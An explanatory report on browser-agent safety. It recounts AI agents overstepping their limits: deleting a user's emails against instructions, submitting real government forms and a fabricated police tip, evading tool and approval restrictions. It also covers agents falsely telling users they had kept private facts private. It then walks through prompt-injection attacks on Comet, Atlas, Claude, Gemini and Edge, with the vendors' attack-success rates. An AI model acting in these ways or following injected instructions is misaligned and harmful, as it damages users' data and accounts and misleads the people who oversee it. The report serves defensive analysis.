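As a quick remedy, Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. Makers could instead build a narrow tool for each service, but the agent would then be less flexible on unfamiliar sites. They could also show users the exact text that goes to the model, although Trail of Bits expects people to approve long documents without reading them. In the longer term, one model could plan the task without seeing untrusted content, while a second model reads that content but can't act.

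### What an origin rule would forbid

The company's main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of origins for each chat, adding the origin of every page a tool loads and every file the user attaches. While the list is empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. Once the list contains one origin, the agent could send them only there. If it contains several, the agent could send no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

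Each file counts as a separate origin. A web search counts as several origins, so the agent may search only while the list is empty.

Applied literally, the rule has these consequences for some everyday tasks:

| Task | Can the agent finish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Archive newsletters on a webmail site | Yes | It needs only one origin |
| Follow a link in an email to see what the sender wants | No | The link leads to a second origin |
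| Search for a hotel and open one of the results | No | The search has already added several origins |
| Compare a laptop's price at two shops | No | The agent can't open the second shop |
| Copy a flight time into an online calendar | No | The airline and the calendar have different origins |
| Upload a CV to a job site | No | The file and the site count as different origins |
| Pay a shop through a separate payment service | No | The payment page has its own origin |

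Even the webmail task could fail if the site handles sign-in or attachments on another host name, which counts as a second origin.

The user could work around some of this by opening both shops in tabs and giving them to the agent. The agent could then compare the prices, because reading open pages needs no new request, but the user would have to place the order. For the flight, the user could start a new chat and type in the time. In both cases the user decides what moves between sites, as people did before agents.

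In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how many tasks the rule might block. They built 28 linked test websites and wrote 56 ordinary tasks for them, 22 of which required passing information from one origin to another. They deliberately included such transfers, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often people ask agents to make them. The rule could also block some of the other 34 tasks, because it keeps an agent off a second site even if the agent carries no information there.

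The rule would prevent the password reset described earlier, in which an agent with access to a mailbox takes over an account at a shop, because the agent couldn't open the shop's site after reading the mailbox. But the rule would also stop the agent from entering an emailed code when the user had asked it to sign in there.

Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect users. Users want many of the transfers between sites, such as collecting laptop specifications from several retailers in an online notebook, and an agent can leak private account details within a single site by posting them in a public comment. The Instagram attack could likewise succeed under Trail of Bits' rule if the agent sent the stolen names to the attacker in an Instagram message.

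## What goes wrong when the agent misreads the task and nobody is attacking?

A browser agent can exceed its user's wishes even when no page it reads contains an attack. A request sets a *task scope*, meaning the actions, objects and recipients it authorises. "Archive the newsletters" authorises one action, archiving, on the newsletters, and no recipients because the task involves sending nothing. The webmail session permits much more, so the agent stays within the task scope only if the model infers that scope correctly and then keeps to it.

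An agent can go beyond what the user authorized for several reasons. The request may be too vague to show what it covers. The user may give a clear rule that later drops out of the text the model receives. The model may guess that the user would also like something extra, such as unsubscribing from newsletters. Or, if a button doesn't work, the agent may reach the goal by a route the user didn't approve.

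### Vague requests

People often disagree about what a request authorises. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one action an agent proposes to take. Three computer-science students decided whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on only 79 of the scenarios.

Ten AI models judged the same scenarios, five times each. Some scenarios come in pairs that differ in a single feature. In one pair, the agent proposes to change the time of a meeting. One user asked for that change, while the other asked only to hear about calendar conflicts. In pairs of this kind, the share of judgments in favor of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points for every model when the user hadn't requested the action. The students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, so they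 often accepted an agent going a little beyond its instructions.

Users can reduce the uncertainty by stating the limits. Three of the models scored between 97.3% and 100% when Pochampally gave them a written policy that settled each case.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how stated limits affect coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish. A third looks like an old leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted that file. One of the researchers works at Quantstamp, a security company.

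The researchers prepared 76 scenarios in two versions, one with a paragraph stating what the user consented to and one without. With the paragraph, Anthropic's Claude Code, running the GLM-4.6 model, never went beyond the request. Without it, the agent did so in 17.1% of runs. For two other models in Claude Code, removing the paragraph raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% and 21.1%. In a broader set of scenarios that also varied in other ways, such as the style of the request, the paragraph lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. A clear statement of scope helps, but perhaps not by much in every case.

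### A rule lost from memory

A clear rule stops protecting the user once the model no longer receives it. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had this problem in February 2026 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, not specifically a browser agent. She ran it on a Mac mini, gave it access to her email and sent it messages from her phone.

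According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had used the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it worked well. She then told it to check her real inbox too, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she approved.

Instead, the agent began removing emails in bulk. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* describes screenshots of Yue repeatedly telling the agent to stop while it carries on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all its processes. The agent later wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, and archiving only takes messages out of the inbox, so she may have been able to recover many of the emails.

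According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier material with a shorter version. Yue believes her instruction to wait for approval disappeared at this point. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, in which case weeks of good behaviour there could not have revealed the problem.

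She wasn't certain of this. Another user suggested that OpenClaw might have had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

The agent's own account doesn't show whether the rule survived compaction. When Yue asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent said that it did and that it had broken the rule. But her question restated the rule, so the model could have given the same answer either way. The agent also said it had saved a new rule to its memory file, requiring approval before any bulk change. That might help if the software reloads the file after each compaction, but the model could still fail to follow the rule.

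Much of this also applies to browser agents. Every new page or screenshot takes up more of the model's context window, and in a long job the user's original instructions may be among the first things the software shortens.

The details of Yue's failed attempt to stop the agent apply less directly to browser agents. Yue had to reach the computer running the agent, whereas the user of a browser extension may be sitting in front of it. But stopping any agent takes time, because the user must first notice the mistake.

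Yue's task needed only permission to read. With a read-only setting like the one Muse offers for email, the agent could have suggested deletions but not carried them out, even after losing her instruction. Yue had asked for *confirmations*, which require the user to approve an action before the agent takes it, but only in a message to the model. If the software had enforced them, that requirement would also have survived compaction.

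### Guessing instead of asking

When a request leaves something unspecified, an agent can ask the user or act on a guess. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks, with 15 simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. Every model asked less often when doing a task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of the tasks.

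The two settings differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show why the models asked less often. In the tasks, nobody showed the model the risky action, and a model that chose a safer action may have had no reason to ask. Even so, a model's answers to questions about permission poorly predict how often it will check with its user.

The software around the model can matter more than the model. Besides the paired test, Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials on 500 harmless tasks, using four coding products. The table shows how often three models went beyond the request in each product.

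| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands is built to ask before it continues, while the other three tend to go ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. The caution didn't obviously reduce task completion, since OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks and the others between 69.9% and 73.5%. But the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out, which may make its results look better than they are.

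The absolute rates may be somewhat too high. Automatic rules flagged runs as overstepping, and a person who rechecked a sample of 50 runs confirmed only about three-quarters of the flags in it. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

None of these four products is a browser agent. A coding agent can often inspect a command before running it, but a browser agent has a harder time predicting what an action will do, because a button on a web page may do more than its label suggests.

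### Working around an obstacle

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives examples of its models taking unintended actions on real websites. It lists four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting round a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

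Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning the model worked around obstacles instead of stopping. In one test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times in that evaluation, the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form on the agency's website, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

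Another model, Claude Mythos 5, was trying to identify the place in a photograph and tried to check a local government's property map. Its tools didn't let it click through the site as a person would. It found working access codes in a settings file that the map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly.

In one case that involved no obstacle, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page to appear first. The model misread the website rather than the request. This mistake is a particular danger for browser agents because sites differ in whether a button opens a review page or completes the transaction.

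The same model also sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated witness report about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions were to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen pages, one of which had a tip form. The instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Judging from the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

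The police department's spam filter caught the tip, which arrived on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, adds that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, and that the department processed none of them.

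Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it disclosed in July and September. The White House described them more harshly, as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic has since moved some tests offline, restricted its page-fetching tools and built software to detect and block such behaviour, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

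These events took place in Anthropic's own tests and internal use, not in customers' browsers, and some of the models lacked a full browser. The form cases still apply closely to browser agents, which routinely fill in and submit forms. They also show that a signed-out agent can still take unwanted actions as well as give wrong answers, because it can submit public forms without signing in.

An agent that works around obstacles can do more damage when it has inherited someone's access. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated permissions. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Kiro is a coding tool, but it also had inherited permissions.

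### Private facts that show in the agent's choices

An agent can also reveal information without stating any of it. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents that learned a private fact on one site and then did a task on another. Neither site contained an attack, and the user had told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website.

In one scenario, the agent looks up the user's role in a trade union's membership list and later registers the user for a community event. The event's site lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or without naming any. Agents that had read the list registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions. The site's operator could then infer that the user was a member.

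The study covers 100 tasks and 9,760 sessions with six models. Agents that held a private fact revealed it through their choices in 61.1% of sessions. When agents had written themselves a note not to share the fact, they still revealed it in 56.7% of sessions, so the leaks did not happen only because agents forgot the user's rule, as Yue thinks hers did. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent wrongly assured the user in its final answer that it had kept the information private.

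Some of these leaks come from requests with conflicting aims. In another scenario, the user asks for resources relevant to them, and the site has a general collection as well as separate ones for clinicians, developers and educators. If the agent opens the clinicians' collection for a clinician, it has found relevant material, but the study counts this as a leak because the general collection would also have completed the task. A user might well prefer the more useful result, though not the false assurance afterwards.

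The same-origin policy can't prevent this. A filter that scans the agent's typed text for private details would miss it too, because the agent only clicked a link that every visitor can see.

### How common are these failures?

The broadest measurement comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised, then expanded them into 286 tasks. For each one, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority.

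In one task, the user asks why a program won't compile and suggests consulting a forum. The agent reports the right fix, but in the process it posts some of the user's sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. The test environment was designed to allow such actions, much as a signed-in session does, but also to let the agent finish the task without them.

The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was nearly the same, at 19.1%.

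The 19.2% includes some tasks with malicious content. The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the pressure to overstep came from an injected instruction in one task and from ordinary circumstances in the other. The agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with an injection and 23.5% of runs without one. Attacks may still be more serious, because an attacker chooses the most damaging action and can keep trying. But a defence that only detects hostile text would miss a large share of these failures.

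Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The questions may not explain all of the difference, since an agent acting more cautiously might both ask more and do less. The user was simulated and always refused unauthorised proposals, whereas a busy person might approve some.

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped, and most everyday tasks may give an agent less occasion to overstep. They therefore go too far in concluding that a user who hands over five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up to the work on overeager coding agents, reports a similar rate of 19.51%, but it generated its scenarios to provoke overstepping. Zhang and colleagues' rate could also be too low in some respects, because they counted only the unauthorised actions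 they had listed in advance, and their short tasks would rarely have caused the kind of memory loss that Yue suspected.

Of these experiments, only *AgentTell* tested browser agents specifically. Pochampally used simulated tools, and Zhang and colleagues used simulated services and files. Their results provide some evidence about the models, many of which could also operate a browser, but they don't measure the mistakes an agent makes when it reads or clicks on a page.

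User reports describe real use, but they can't show how often agents go wrong. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected. In 498 of these (7.5%), the agent acted outside the task. In another 276 (4.2%), it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. There were 81 complaints about unnecessary questions.

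These are shares of the reported failures, not of all the tasks that people gave to agents. Nobody knows how many tasks went well and were never posted about, and people are more likely to write about dramatic failures. Many of the posts came from coding communities, so they provide little evidence about agents that shop or sort mail. The language model missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people checked.

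The researchers then asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, giving each person five types to consider. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many of these users had encountered it. The users' memory was also unreliable. Of the 16 people who considered excessive flattery or apology, 13 had encountered it, but none of the 73 mentioned it when first asked to recall a failure. Users also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, so the worst cases may be missing from reports.

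Public incident databases have a similar problem. Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two of them and found that the reports rarely record consistently whether the agent needed approval or what it was able to do, so readers often can't tell whether a narrower permission would have prevented the harm. Researchers would also need records of successful tasks to calculate a failure rate, and the companies that run the agents are best placed to keep them.

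## What goes wrong when the agent reads hostile content?

An agent's own mistakes cause accidental damage, but an attacker who gets the agent to read hostile text can aim for a particular result, such as a deleted folder or a parcel sent to another address, and can try again if the first attempt fails.

As with Hardy's compiler, the attacker supplies only an instruction. The user's session or connector supplies the authority, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. In a post about securing Atlas, OpenAI contrasts older attacks, which deceive the person or exploit a flaw in the browser's software, with this kind, which targets the agent inside the browser. Hossen's consent-screen test and the theft of an embedded page's content from Atlas both worked this way.

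An attacker can reach many users without choosing a particular victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes, which threatens every user whose agent summarises it. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user.

### A request to tidy up

Rousseau (2025), in *From Inbox to Wipeout*, describes an attack on Comet that put a user's Google Drive files in the trash. Rousseau works for Straiker, which sells security for AI agents. The demonstration went as follows:

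1. The user connected Comet to Gmail and Google Drive. The connectors let it read mail, browse files, and move, rename or delete them.
2. An outsider sent the user a polite email that looked like a note from a colleague. It contained a list of housekeeping jobs for the Drive, including the deletion of certain types of file and of any file outside a folder.
3. The user asked Comet to check their email and complete their recent organisation tasks.
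4. Comet searched the inbox, found the outsider's list and treated it as part of the job.
5. Comet moved the matching files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

The user never had to open the email or click a link. Comet used three permissions, and the user's request didn't need all of them equally:

| What Comet did | Permission it used | Did the user's request need it? |
|---|---|---|
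| Found and read the email | Reading Gmail | Yes |
| Looked for files that matched the list | Browsing Google Drive | Yes, if a genuine task involved files |
| Moved the files to the trash | Deleting from Google Drive | Only if a genuine task involved deletion |

Rousseau describes this as an agent going far beyond the user's explicit request, which is only partly fair. Deleting files would clearly have been out of scope if the user had asked for a summary of the inbox. But this user told Comet to find the tasks in the inbox and do them, without saying what they were. One task it found there was tidying a Drive, which is an organisation task.

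The agent's best reason to refuse would have been that the email came from an outsider, who has no business giving the user tasks. But the user hadn't said whose tasks the agent should carry out, and a real colleague might have sent much the same list. The user's request in effect let anyone who could email the user write part of the agent's instructions. A connector without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion, however Comet interpreted the email.

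The attack fits the usual definition of prompt injection, since Comet wrongly followed an outsider's text as an instruction. The Hacker News reported that it involved no prompt injection, because it relied on polite, orderly requests rather than an obvious trick. A filter that looks for suspicious language would have found little in those requests.

Rousseau believes that the polite tone and numbered steps made the agent less likely to object. The post does not compare the email with a blunter one, and the politeness study it cites measured how accurately a model answered multiple-choice questions. The breadth of the user's request may be enough to explain why the agent did not object.

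The post also compares the attack to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which malicious software permanently destroyed data. Comet only moved files to the trash, where a user who noticed in time could normally recover them. Rousseau warns that the damage could still spread to other people if the agent has access to shared folders.

Anthropic had found a similar weakness in its own browser extension before a limited release in August 2025. Jeffrey's *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* describes a test in which an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for the user's mail to be deleted for security reasons. Claude permanently deleted the mail without asking the user.

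### Attacks on five products

The problem also affects products other than Comet, the one Straiker tested. Zenity (2026) disclosed its first attacks in March, mainly on Comet, and presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Like Straiker, Zenity sells protection for AI agents. The table lists the main outcomes from Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* and the access that made each one possible.

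| Product | What the attack achieved | Access the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Deleted live servers | The user's Amazon Web Services account |
| Edge with Copilot | Corrupted an entire database | A database tool on the user's computer |
| Atlas | Placed an order on the user's card, for delivery to the attacker | The user's Amazon account |
| Claude in Chrome | Took over Slack, X and Claude accounts, copied Gmail messages and shared the whole Google Drive | The user's mailbox and signed-in accounts |
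| Comet | Took over the user's 1Password account and everything stored in it | An unlocked 1Password extension |

The attack on Claude began with one email in an inbox that the user wanted summarized. Claude then ran password resets for the user's other accounts, a real case of the mailbox problem described earlier. SC Media, a security news site that covered the talk, adds that the agent could also get past two-step logins by waiting for the codes to arrive by email. According to Zenity, the attack worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

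On Amazon, Atlas filled the user's basket and replaced the delivery address with the attacker's. Something blocked it from checking out, so it asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. In SC Media's slightly different account, Rufus swapped a cheap item for an Xbox. In both versions, a restriction on one agent failed because the user's account could also buy things through another, so a limit on purchases has to cover every way the account can make them.

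The deletion of the Amazon servers began with false entries in the browser's history. A hostile site can add such entries, and the agent may later read them as facts about the user. They stay until the user clears the history, so the damage can come long after the user has closed the hostile page. On Edge, the same technique leaked the user's whole browsing history.

In the database attack, the agent's access came from running on the user's computer rather than from a website's cookie. Developers often run tools on their own computers that trust any request from the same machine, including one sent by an agent in the user's browser. A remote browser could not have reached that database, because it would have been running on a server in a data centre.

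The attack on 1Password ended with the attacker holding the user's passwords, but the attacker didn't need to steal any to get in, because the user had already unlocked the extension.

### How the vendors replied

Zenity reported the flaws to all five companies before publishing. Only Google patched every flaw reported to it, and it paid the researchers a $1,000 reward, according to SC Media. The other companies said they could not reproduce some findings, had seen some before, or did not think some were worth fixing. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that some vendors described the behaviour as intended.

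A failure to reproduce an attack is hard to interpret. The vendor may have already fixed the vulnerability, or the model may just have refused that time, since the same text can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

Perplexity blocked Comet's agent from opening files on the user's computer. Zenity bypassed the block twice by writing the files' addresses in forms that the filter didn't recognise, and reported those gaps too. SC Media wrote in August that Perplexity had fixed the flaw. OpenAI closed Atlas four days after the talk, as it had already planned.

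Google has been less consistent than its response to Zenity suggests. In late 2025, the security company Cato Networks showed that an attacker could hide instructions for an AI browser in a link to a genuine website. The Hacker News reports that Perplexity and Microsoft patched their browsers, while Google rated the problem low severity and declined to fix it. The attack didn't work on Claude's extension or Atlas.

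Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told CTech, "This is not a bug we can patch away." He has a product to sell, but companies that make browser agents say something similar. Google describes the model that plans Gemini's actions in Chrome as inherently vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads untrusted pages. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A patch can close one route, as Perplexity's did, but the model can still mistake a stranger's instructions for the user's.

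### Have attackers harmed real users?

Straiker and Zenity chose the accounts, the user's request and the hostile message for their demonstrations. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible and how much damage one could do, but not how often a user's agent meets hostile content or how often it then obeys it.

There is little public evidence of attacks on real users. PointGuard AI, which sells AI security and would have little reason to play down the threat, acknowledges in *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

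The closest case of a real loss is a second-hand report in Search Engine Journal. A cybersecurity expert in California found charges on his credit card and traced them to an add-on he had installed for Claude. He said the add-on contained instructions to buy gift accounts using the digital wallet on his computer. Here too, the attacker's instructions relied on the user's own access, in this case his payment details. However, the hostile text came from the add-on he had installed, not from a web page or email that his agent read.

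Incident counts can mislead by including researchers' tests as real attacks. The OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classifies Zenity's WhatsApp attack on Atlas as harm that has already occurred, but also describes it as a proof of concept.

The shortage of confirmed cases is perhaps only slightly reassuring. An attack appears in a website's records as the user's own action, and victims may blame themselves or an ordinary hacker. Attackers may also still find people easier to deceive than agents.

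### What the vendors measure

AI companies estimate the risk by attacking their own models and reporting an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Anthropic publishes a rate for browser use. Its test for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, has 110 scenarios, each with a hostile instruction that the agent is certain to encounter in a screenshot or in the text of a page. Anthropic made ten attempts at each scenario, and a program checked whether the attack had worked.

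Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, a product that can control a browser, with and without a set of safeguards called auto mode. One safeguard checks incoming content for injected instructions, and another can block dangerous actions.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
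| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Customers never get the version without safeguards, because Cowork always inspects incoming content. Anthropic says every successful attack occurred in a low-severity scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

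Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 occurred in sessions where the product had passed a request to an earlier Claude model. The product does this as a precaution when Fable 5.1's filters for hacking and biology flag a request, but the earlier model is more easily misled and then controls the browser.

These figures show considerable progress. Jeffrey reports that before the 2025 release of Claude for Chrome, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", called the lower figure "catastrophic". The tests have since changed, so the older and newer figures aren't strictly comparable.

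The zeros don't rule out a low success rate. Even if all 1,100 attempts were independent, a true success rate of about 0.27% would produce no successes in about one in twenty runs of the test. Anthropic also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused them, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the current model and its safeguards.

In Anthropic's coding tests, the success rate of injection attacks depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without safeguards against injection, it succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios. With Anthropic's check on incoming content, the first attacker succeeded in 0.39%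 of attempts and the stronger one in 18.21%. Anthropic points out that most criminals can't practise on the exact task they mean to attack, so these rates exaggerate the everyday risk. But a low rate may be due as much to a weak attacker as to a strong model.

OpenAI's figures are less specific to browsers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates from an August 2026 update for attacks hidden in material the agent processes: 3.77% for the Sol version of GPT-5.6, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. TechRepublic cautions that these are rates in test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

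A VentureBeat comparison in June 2026 found no published injection rate for Google's Gemini 3 models. An outside figure comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies. It covers coding, using software tools and controlling a computer through its screen, but has no separate browser category. In the September results in Anthropic's card, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 1.0% against Fable 5.1 and between 24% and 53% against most models from other developers.

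The results depend heavily on the choice of attacks. In OpenAI's tests, Luna was the hardest of the three GPT-5.6 versions to mislead and Sol the easiest. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the order was reversed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. By September, after the benchmark had gained new scenarios and attacks, Opus 5's rate was 4.8%.

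### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker who fails once can usually send another message. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Without safeguards, each attack attempt against Fable 5.1 has a 2.64% chance of succeeding and a 97.36% chance of failing. If attempts are independent, the probability that ten all fail is 0.9736^10, or about 76.5%, so the attacker has a 23.5% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at 26 attempts and reaches 93% at 100.

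The formula gives too high a figure because real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists an attack once will often resist it again. Tests that record repeated attempts show how large the error is. The last row uses VentureBeat's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a computer through its screen.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success, by the formula | At least one success, measured |
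|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, browser, no safeguards | 2.64% | 10 | 23.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The measured figures are lower than the formula predicts but still several times the success rate for one attempt. With safeguards on, at least one of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded 57.1% of the time.

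Attackers can also send one message to many people. The expected number of successes is then the number of agents that read the message multiplied by the average success rate, even if the attempts aren't independent. At an average success rate of 2.64%, a message read by a thousand agents would succeed against about 26 of them on average.

An attacker could succeed more often by testing attacks first and using the ones that work best. All 29 successes against Fable 5.1 came from ten scenarios, where 29% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, an attack would succeed against about 290 in a thousand agents running without safeguards.

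With auto mode on, the only successful attack in the browser test was one of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5. At that rate, about 900 attacks would succeed if a million such agents each faced one similar attack, though a single success is a poor basis for an estimate.

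## What does speed add, and can a person step in?

When an agent has misread its task or followed an attacker's instructions, it keeps causing damage until it finishes or someone stops it. The damage can grow quickly even though a browser agent's individual clicks are slow, because the agent rarely pauses over a doubtful step, one click can affect thousands of items, and the user may be doing something else.

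### How long one action takes

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed AI agents that operate a whole desktop computer. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 11 seconds per action when it had to look at a new screenshot after each one. It was faster when it could send several actions together, such as clicking a field, typing a word and pressing Enter. In a single run timed in *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a browser agent was faster still.

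| Agent | Actions | Total time | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one action at a time | 16.5 | 182.7 s | 11.1 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, several actions at a time | 19.9 | 126.8 s | 6.4 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, several at a time, less reasoning | 19.1 | 89.5 s | 4.7 s |
| Browser agent, single run | 43 | 159.2 s | 3.7 s |

The first three rows are averages over 50 desktop tasks. A person who knows a website can often click faster than any of these agents.

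An agent spends most of its time on the model's reasoning. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) reports that a single reasoning step in a browser agent takes 5 to 15 seconds. Aggarwal and colleagues tried speeding up the computer rather than the model, cutting the computer's processing time from 12.68 to 0.34 seconds per task. The agent's overall time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, partly because the agent received screenshots before the program had finished responding and had to look again.

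Slow reasoning is itself a risk because the page may change before the agent clicks. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes an agent playing a colour-matching game. The agent chose the cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The click would have landed on orange, but monitoring software detected the change and discarded it. In an inbox, a new message can push the list down a row while the agent is deciding, so the agent might tick the wrong message. The check for such changes in *Atomicity for Agents* added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

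So *machine speed* is best thought of as a steady pace that the agent can keep up for hours without anyone watching, in several tabs if its software allows. Slowness may even make supervision less likely. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use a computer-use agent called Magentic-UI. Eight of them wanted to do other things while it ran, largely because it was slow. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that businesses also tolerate delays of minutes, because the same work can take people hours. Some run their agents in hourly or overnight batches.

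### Carrying on regardless

A person about to do something drastic may hesitate, but an agent can recognise a problem and still go ahead, as *SEAM* (2026) shows. In its tests, the evidence that an action would cause harm appeared on a different screen from the action, for example in an email that the agent read before filling in a booking form. In one part of the study, agents carried out the harmful action without telling the user in 14.5% to 76.7% of runs, depending on the set-up. They carried it out and told the user in less than 2%.

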